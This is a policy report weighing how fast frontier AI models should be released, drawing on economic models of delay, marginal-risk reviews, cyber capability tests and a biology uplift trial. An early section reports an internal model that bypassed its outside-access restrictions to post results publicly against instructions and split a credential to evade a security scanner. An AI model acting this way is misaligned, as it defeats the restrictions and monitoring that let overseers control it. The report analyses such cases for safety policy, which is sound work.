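OpenAI releases a series of increasingly capable models, studies how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a developer needs experience from real use. It also argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI and regulate it while the stakes are fairly low, whereas society might otherwise have only "one shot to get it right".

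OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company withheld GPT-2 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It thought developers could only practise for that leap by treating existing models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects steady progress, in which each system helps developers make the next one safe. On this view, withholding several models would combine their effects into a larger and more disruptive jump.

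Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. GPT-2's staged release looks more like an early example of iterative deployment than an exception to it.

Only some delays lead to a larger jump in capability. Suppose a company builds a new model every three months, and each scores 10 points higher than the last. If it releases every model three months late, the public still gets improvements of 10 points at a time. If it withholds two models and releases the third, the public gets a 30-point improvement at once. OpenAI's argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause on releases while training continues than against a fixed waiting period.

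### When does release teach something in time?

Early release helps a developer prevent harm if it can detect a problem and correct or withdraw the model before the damage becomes serious. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model that could work alone for long periods. They told the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

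OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a system that monitors a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored employees' access. When it replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

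OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, and it is good evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss. But all of that use happened inside the company, which could monitor the model and switch it off, so the evidence supports gradual, supervised access more than early public release.

OpenAI quickly closed the post on GitHub, but other people had already seen the model's new training method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was harmless, but instructions for making a pathogen would be just as hard to take back.

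Evidence from public use can also arrive too late to inform later releases. OpenAI spent almost nine months releasing GPT-2 and studying its effects. A company that launched a new model every two months would release four more in that time, and they might share any problem found in the first.

Frequent release therefore works best for finding and fixing harms that are common, visible and fairly minor. If a chatbot gives offensive answers, users will complain within days and the developer can change it. Frequent release works less well for rare catastrophes, because a year without an attack could mean either that the model is no use to attackers or that no capable attacker has tried yet. The first clear evidence of danger might be the attack itself, and if the model's weights were open, the developer could not then withdraw it. Critics told Fortune that OpenAI's approach exposes the public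 to harmful capabilities before the company has fully dealt with them, and one called it "reckless experimenting".

OpenAI says it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, and that it might restrict a risky model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. Iterative deployment is therefore compatible with withholding a capability. The disagreement is about how much evidence a developer needs before withholding one, and whether the developer should make that decision.

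### How much do users gain?

Some of the best evidence comes from software development, where people adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their output.

Developers who used every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and finished only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of these apps failed to find even a modest audience.

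Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if a product depends equally on code and human review, and the amount of review stays the same, 2.8 times as much code produces only 24% more finished work, and even unlimited code only 26% more.

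These figures may understate the benefit because they exclude software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, and do not directly measure quality. In randomised trials with 4,867 developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that an early autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. But Demirer and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower.

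When a new model is delayed, users lose only the difference between it and the best model they already have. In the GitHub study, agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%. If those agents had arrived six weeks late, a developer who would have adopted them immediately would have lost 20% of six weeks' normal releases, or about 1.2 weeks' worth. Users would probably lose less from a delay to an ordinary new model, because the move from autocomplete to agents changed the tool as well as the model.

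### Does slow adoption make delay cheap?

Many organisations would not start using a new model in its first six weeks anyway. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that more often than not, making a technology available has failed to get people to use it. European engineers led the early development of the car, for example, but high costs and a shortage of suitable roads kept it a niche product.

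How much a delay costs depends on why adoption is slow. Suppose a model will eventually be worth $100 million a week to its users, but only $5 million a week in its first six weeks. If firms are slow because they have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, they can do much of that during the delay with the models they already have. A six-week delay then costs only the benefits of those first six weeks, about $30 million. But if firms can't start preparing until the model is out, they reach every stage of adoption six weeks later, and the delay eventually costs $600 million.

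The first case is probably more common in ordinary business, because firms are mostly learning to use AI in general, and a newer model often replaces the current one before most of them have adopted it. Medical research may be closer to the second. If a model would help chemists find a drug, releasing the model six weeks late could delay the drug by six weeks, which would harm patients years later.

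### Who pays for a delay?

Small firms and inexperienced workers may lose more than average. In Cui and colleagues' trials, less experienced developers gained more from AI, and Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. Large companies are also more likely to get early access as selected partners, so a restricted release can give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

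Independent researchers lose the chance to test a model and check its developer's claims. But they can also be priced out of an unrestricted market. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. Running a single software benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars. If this continues, access to the best models may become concentrated among large organisations even without deliberate restrictions.

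Most users with ordinary needs have alternatives. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered many of the best deals at low and medium prices, while closed models dominated where accuracy mattered most. Delaying a frontier model therefore most harms people who need its extra ability, such as a scientist whose problem is too difficult for existing models.

Customers abroad can turn to another country's suppliers. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites a study by the research organisation RAND finding that China's share of the global market rose from about 3% to 13% after DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek gained most in developing countries and countries with closer ties to China. Its low prices and open weights may explain the shift better than American restrictions do, but it shows that many customers will switch suppliers.

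A developer that delays a release when its rivals do not also loses sales to them. In Gan's model of competing labs, these lost sales account for about nine tenths of a lab's loss from another month's delay. Much of this is not a loss to society, since customers who switch still get a model, although they may like it less. A rule that applied to all developers would prevent most of these lost sales, but users would still lose out from the delay.

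### What laboratories can use and the public cannot

A developer can use its own model as soon as training ends. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff had access to an unreleased model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture.

If models improve exponentially, this gap widens even when the wait before release stays the same. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a developer that keeps each model to itself for three months can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its customers can. With a six-month wait, it can handle tasks more than twice as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, a three-month wait would be enough for the developer to handle tasks twice as long as its customers can.

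A large gap between the models that AI companies use themselves and those they release would give a few companies a great deal of power. They could use their best models to build even better ones, or to enter their customers' markets with tools that those customers cannot buy. Governments would find it harder to regulate abilities they did not know about. OpenAI itself has argued for wide access partly because it would decentralise power.

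Release control can make this problem worse because it keeps a model from everyone except the company that built it. Development pacing avoids this because the company does not get the model early either. Anthropic's November 2026 decision to pause general release widened the gap between the company and outsiders, while its decision to wait 14 days before using a new model for research narrowed it slightly. Giving independent testers early access and disclosing what internal models can do would help outsiders understand the gap, but would not remove the company's advantage.

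### Does national advantage depend on wide adoption?

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries benefit from using AI throughout their economies, rather than a sprint to build AGI first. Governments have often treated AI as a race to build the most capable model, and Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race.

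Ding bases this partly on earlier technologies. Masoud, who adopts Ding's argument, points out that electricity transformed American industry only decades after the invention of the dynamo, once factories had reorganised and workers had retrained. Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by restricting the emigration of skilled steam engineers, but many left anyway and the technology spread. Masoud concludes that the United States should help other countries pay for data centres and training, because otherwise they will buy Chinese systems that come with Chinese standards.

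China seems to be following a similar strategy. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), congressional testimony published by Brookings, says that Chinese policymakers are less interested in reaching AGI than in using AI across many industries. Their progress is less clear. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the US Senate that China's weak capacity for spreading technology left it far from being a scientific superpower. But the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI.

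Even if Ding is right, countries can adopt AI widely without making every capability available. A port that uses AI to schedule ships does not need a model that can break into computer networks. Masoud also supports tight controls on technology with direct military uses, along with easier access for partners that meet security requirements. The Stimson Center argues that wide deployment depends on public trust and safety, so a serious accident could reduce a country's adoption of AI more than a short delay would.

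A delay of a few weeks matters little in a race that lasts decades. Permanent or unpredictable restrictions are more likely to drive customers away, because governments expect to rely on AI infrastructure for years. Masoud warns that frequent policy changes put the United States at a disadvantage. The Commerce Department, for example, abandoned its diffusion framework four months after issuing it.

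Ding's argument is weaker if AI does not develop like electricity. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, the first country to build such a system might extend its lead before wide adoption had much effect. But delaying public release would not necessarily give up that lead, because the developer could still use the model for its own research.

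## When do economic models favour slower diffusion?

Economists compare what society loses by waiting with what it gains. Much of their case for waiting rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more.

Suppose a technology is worth $100 million if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm that nobody can undo. Adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = $40 million on average, so adoption passes a simple cost-benefit test. If waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = $81 million on average, because society would adopt the technology only if it is safe. The wait would be pointless if it revealed nothing, and much less useful if society could stop using the technology as soon as harm appeared.

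### Technologies that are hard to give up

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this idea to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that already use it cannot switch back, and the damage continues. The damage grows with the technology's quality, since a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

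A sector should switch when:

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*d* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their yearly growth rates, and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The product of these three is the yearly risk of getting stuck. The brackets contain the loss from getting stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the damage *d* exceeds the new technology's output. The model adds up each side over future years, using a discount rate *ρ* to give later years less weight.

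In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the two technologies start out equally good and the old one improves by 2% a year. There is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would get stuck, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. The discount rate is 4%. With these values, the condition gives the following path, as long as no disaster happens.

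| Year | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly because a disaster still seems fairly likely and the new technology is barely better than the old one. It speeds up as *μ*, the perceived probability of a disaster, falls. The damage that society should be willing to risk in a sector is roughly proportional to 1/*μ*, so when *μ* is already small, each further fall makes the technology acceptable in many more sectors.

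The faster-improving technology gets its first users after 9 years instead of 18, but takes 59 years to reach every sector instead of 43. Full adoption takes longer because faster growth also makes the damage from a disaster grow faster. If a sector stuck with the technology after a disaster loses a net $1 this year, and the loss grows with the technology, the total loss is worth $71 today at 2.6% growth (1/0.014) and $500 at 3.8% (1/0.002). This result requires the damage to be larger than the technology's output. When it is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

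Private firms adopt too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. In one version of the example, a firm counts the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector that could cause damage of 4 counts only 2. At 2.6% growth, the firm switches after about 29 years, 11 years earlier than it should. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could do great harm to democracy and still be profitable for the social media platforms that carry it.

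A tax tailored to each sector would correct both problems, but would require detailed knowledge of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and lets the others choose whether to use it. This resembles releasing a model to the public with its cyber functions blocked.

The slow start depends on assumptions that may not suit AI. If the new technology were already 50% better than the old one, 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately and all of them within 29 years. The example also assumes that society can learn about a technology nobody is using. In the slower-growth case, the chance of a disaster falls from 20% to 9% before the first sector switches. Acemoglu and Lensman think people could recognise many misuses without wide adoption, but acknowledge that early use might speed up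 learning, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors first. If OpenAI is right that developers learn mainly from real use, they would learn very little during most of that 18-year wait.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning and asks how much risk of human extinction society should accept in exchange for growth. Society decides how many years to run an advanced AI that raises consumption by *g* a year, but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone each year. It should continue until:

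*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

The function *u*(*c*) is the utility people get from consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption. The ratio *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, where people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If the AI produces 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should run it until *v* rises from 6 to 10.

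How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption. To raise *v* by 4, to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. When *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years.

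| Curvature (*γ*) | Growth in consumption at 1% yearly risk | Years of use | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

At a 2% yearly risk, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so in the model society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and doubling the risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from 40 years of use to none.

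When *γ* is above 1, there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from consumption. With Jones's numbers, someone with a *γ* of 2 should accept at most a 14% risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, and someone with a *γ* of 3 at most 8%. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so might accept larger risks.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because, unlike extra consumption, an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. According to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, Jones's institute at Stanford, the acceptable risk rises from 4% to 25% or more if AI halves the death rate. To illustrate, suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount future years by 1%. The rest of their lives is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 times as much as this year. Halving the death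 rate raises this to 67, which would justify a one-off risk of up to 25%.

In Jones's basic model, it can be best for society to refuse a technology or stop using it, but there is no reason to wait and use it later, because the yearly risk never falls. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to let safety improve during a pause. Houlden's original code contained an error, but in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases.

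### When delay costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers much larger gains in life expectancy, from AI that surpasses humans and can reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without such AI, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and gives them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk of extinction. They should therefore accept any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

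The choice changes if safety research makes a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a constant rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best time to launch is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, they should launch immediately. Another year's wait is worthwhile only while it removes more risk from the launch than it adds through deaths beforehand. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these delays:

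| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is best when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait removes most of the risk. If it barely improves, people die during the wait and the launch is still almost as dangerous.

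The best delay also depends on the size of the medical benefit. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, but it is 19.5 years if success adds only 20 years of life. Bostrom acknowledges that an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify waiting 50 years, because far fewer people would die in the meantime. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his conclusion completely.

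These calculations assume steady safety progress and a system that is ready to launch at any time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built the system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with safety work. Many of his scenarios therefore favour building it quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which this report calls release control. If safety tests are informative, the length of the pause should depend on their results.

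Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy, but he also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving work to less careful countries or by letting computing power build up for a sudden leap afterwards.

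### Pacing development when safety progress is uncertain

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator that slows development can keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without letting the country fall behind a foreign rival. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces that risk, which nobody has measured.

Unlike Gan's racing model, this one has a single lab that follows the regulator's rules. It needs at least this many months to make its final model safe enough:

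months needed ≥ ln(*h*/*c*)/(*a* × *k*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating the final model without any safety knowledge, *c* is the ceiling, *k* is the fastest that safety knowledge can grow at an assumed level of research productivity, and *a* is the ratio of actual to assumed productivity. In Gan's example, *h* is 57 times the ceiling and *k* is 0.236 a month, so the lab needs at least 4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months if *a* is 1. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the lab has 30 months. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the lab needs more than 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. The regulator can keep both only if *a* is at least 0.57.

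Even that minimum is optimistic, because it assumes all computing power goes to safety research for the whole 30 months. Gan therefore proposes that the lab spend a year on safety research alone, then follow its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so the original schedule takes up 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. At that value, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

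If the regulator has evidence that *a* is at least 1, a cheaper plan costs customers only 4.1%. Research that measures how well safety work reduces danger could therefore make a slowdown much less costly. But as in the racing model, slowing down can increase danger if safety research achieves nothing. In one such example from Gan, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

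Gan and Bostrom favour pausing at different times. In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. What the lab learns early makes every later model safer, and the model it has during the pause is fairly safe. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts after about nine months. That pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so pausing at the wrong time would do much less harm than not pausing at all.

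The 75% is again the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the project's judgement that stricter regulation would lower the risk to about 40%.

### Why the models disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the models delay different things. Acemoglu and Lensman model the adoption of a technology that improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gan models development, so a pause prevents more capable systems from existing. Bostrom's final pause comes after a system exists but before its developer has fully deployed it. In Jones's model, running the AI produces both the growth and the danger, so society cannot develop it safely and delay only its use. Someone could therefore want rapid development but slow adoption in the most dangerous sectors, though this would not help if the main danger were an AI system escaping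 from its developer.

The economic models also assume that somebody can choose the pace of diffusion, but a company that withholds an AI model has time to learn only until someone else releases a substitute.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, how fast a technology should spread depends most on whether adoption can be reversed. At 2.6% growth, full adoption should take 22 years if a tenth of sectors could not go back after adopting the technology, 43 years if half could not, and 53 years if none could. This supports releasing the same capability sooner through controlled access, which a developer can withdraw, than through open weights.

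The models also differ in how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns simply by waiting, while in Gan's, a lab has to give up computing power to learn faster. In Bostrom's, learning is fastest once the finished system exists. If Bostrom is right, early delays would achieve less than a pause just before deployment.

Discounting can favour either speed or delay. In Acemoglu and Lensman's faster-growth example, raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% cuts the time to full adoption from 59 years to under 32, because lasting damage counts for less. In one of Bostrom's examples, a 3% discount rate lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, because centuries of extra life count for less. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the same rate shortens the delay from 9.2 years to 6.7, because people are impatient for the better life. In Jones's basic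 model, the discount rate does not affect the best choice.

Bostrom's results also depend heavily on whose welfare counts. In the same 9.4-year example, someone with ten years left to live should prefer to launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to launch after almost 13 years. The formula leaves out future generations, and Bostrom stresses in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis does not settle which timeline is best overall.

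Suppose the aim is instead to maximise the chance that humanity survives. The drawback of waiting is then the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If that risk is 0.1% a year, and superintelligence would eliminate it, the best delay in the same example rises from 9.4 years to about 38. At 1% a year, it is about 17. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly weighs the risk of launching AI against other threats to humanity, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could still be rational. Binder warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take larger risks, and that they may be the ones who decide when to launch.

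## What evidence should set the pace, and how would a decision use it?

In most of these economic models, waiting is worthwhile only if somebody learns or builds something useful in the meantime. Anyone deciding on a particular release therefore needs to know how much harm the AI model could add, and whether a few months of testing would reveal it.

### Marginal risk

Policy researchers call the added harm marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines it as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. For example, a model that gives someone biological information also available on Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk.

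Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk in six steps. The reviewer names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without the model, and describes current defences. The reviewer then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states any assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked did not complete all these steps. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong.

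In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that the risk added by open models varied with the type of misuse. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no successful criminal use and defenders could use the same tools. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images, because people could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. For software flaws, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption needs fresh evidence after Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

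Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A new open-weight model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine, but almost nothing to what they can do with last month's open-weight model. Comparing each model only with the latest release could produce the same ratchet as OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards to match rivals. A reviewer could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available a year earlier.

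Kapoor and colleagues consider their framework an incomplete basis for release decisions because it does not weigh the benefits of release and cannot cover unforeseen dangers. A fuller review would measure at least five things.

| What to measure | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Simulated attacks and timed tasks | The strongest models have outgrown many of the tests |
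| Real-world uplift | Randomised trials with people | Trials are slow, and few people succeed with or without AI |
| Time to a substitute | Lag of open-weight models, mostly two to seven months | The lag differs between capabilities |
| Speed of defence | Patch counts from Project Glasswing | Counts of patches do not reveal how many attacks they prevented |
| Benefits lost by waiting | Prices and developers' output | It is hard to isolate the contribution of one model |

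### Tests of dangerous capability

In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview captured the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which the earlier version had failed to capture, in 3 of 10.

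These samples are small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The networks were also undefended, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. On the other hand, the model was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than the model did in the test. The change between the two versions also complicates a release review, because approval of one version would not cover a stronger one with the same name.

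AISI also estimates how long a cyber task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. The test could show that the model was near or beyond the top of the scale, but not how far beyond.

METR, a research non-profit, has the same problem with its broader set of software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model would complete half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had enlarged the set earlier that year, but it reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer.

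Shorter horizons are also uncertain, because METR does not know exactly how long people need for each task. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for this might reduce the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%. After correction, a measured horizon of ten hours could therefore be anywhere from four to ten hours.

The 50% figure also averages over large differences between tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A model with a modest average could be completely reliable at a task that makes it dangerous, so a reviewer needs to test that task directly.

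Running METR's tests takes at least one or two weeks, which is short compared with the time before a substitute appears. Writing harder tasks and finding experts to time them takes much longer, and has to happen before the next model is ready.

Reviewers also need to know that they are testing the model people will use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. The report adds that independent testers often find substantially lower scores than developers report. Tests can also miss faults that appear in real use, as OpenAI found when its staff used an unreleased model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated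 information.

### How much does a model help people?

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in the largest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

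Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because far fewer people succeeded than anyone expected.

| | Internet only | With AI |
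|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The trial is therefore decent evidence against the very large effect the forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

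Hong and colleagues found some signs of a smaller effect. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether an increase of that size is dangerous depends on how much harm each extra success could do, so it might be tolerable for petty fraud but not for attempts to start a pandemic.

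Participants' experience suggests that AI did not help more partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning, errors that novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching someone do them.

AI seems to help much more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), notes that some earlier uplift trials had only eight to ten participants. A reviewer who looked only at computer-based tasks would probably overestimate the danger from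 novices, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work.

But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They tested novices, whereas a trained biologist might recognise a model's mistakes and get more out of its correct answers. They also tested models from mid-2025 and published the results about six months after the trial ended. Given how far open-weight models usually lag, an open-weight substitute for the tested models might already have been available by then. Uplift trials can inform a release decision only if developers give researchers access well before the planned release date, or if governments accept results from older models as a rough guide.

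### A worked release decision

A simple calculation with invented inputs can show how good a test has to be to justify waiting for it. Suppose a model would bring its users benefits worth 5 units a month for 12 months, or 60 in total. If it is dangerous, it also causes 500 units of harm. A two-month test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the developer withholds every model it flags.

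If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it now is worth:

60 − 500*p*

After the test, only ten months of benefits remain, worth 50 units. A safe model passes 90% of the time, so it brings 45 units on average. A dangerous model slips through 20% of the time and then does 450 more harm than good, an average loss of 90. Testing first is therefore worth:

45(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 45 − 135*p*

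The two options are equal when *p* is 15/365, or about 4.1%. Testing first is better above that point. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Situation | Waiting is better if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4.1% |
| The test never flags a safe model | 2.8% |
| The test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 8.1% |
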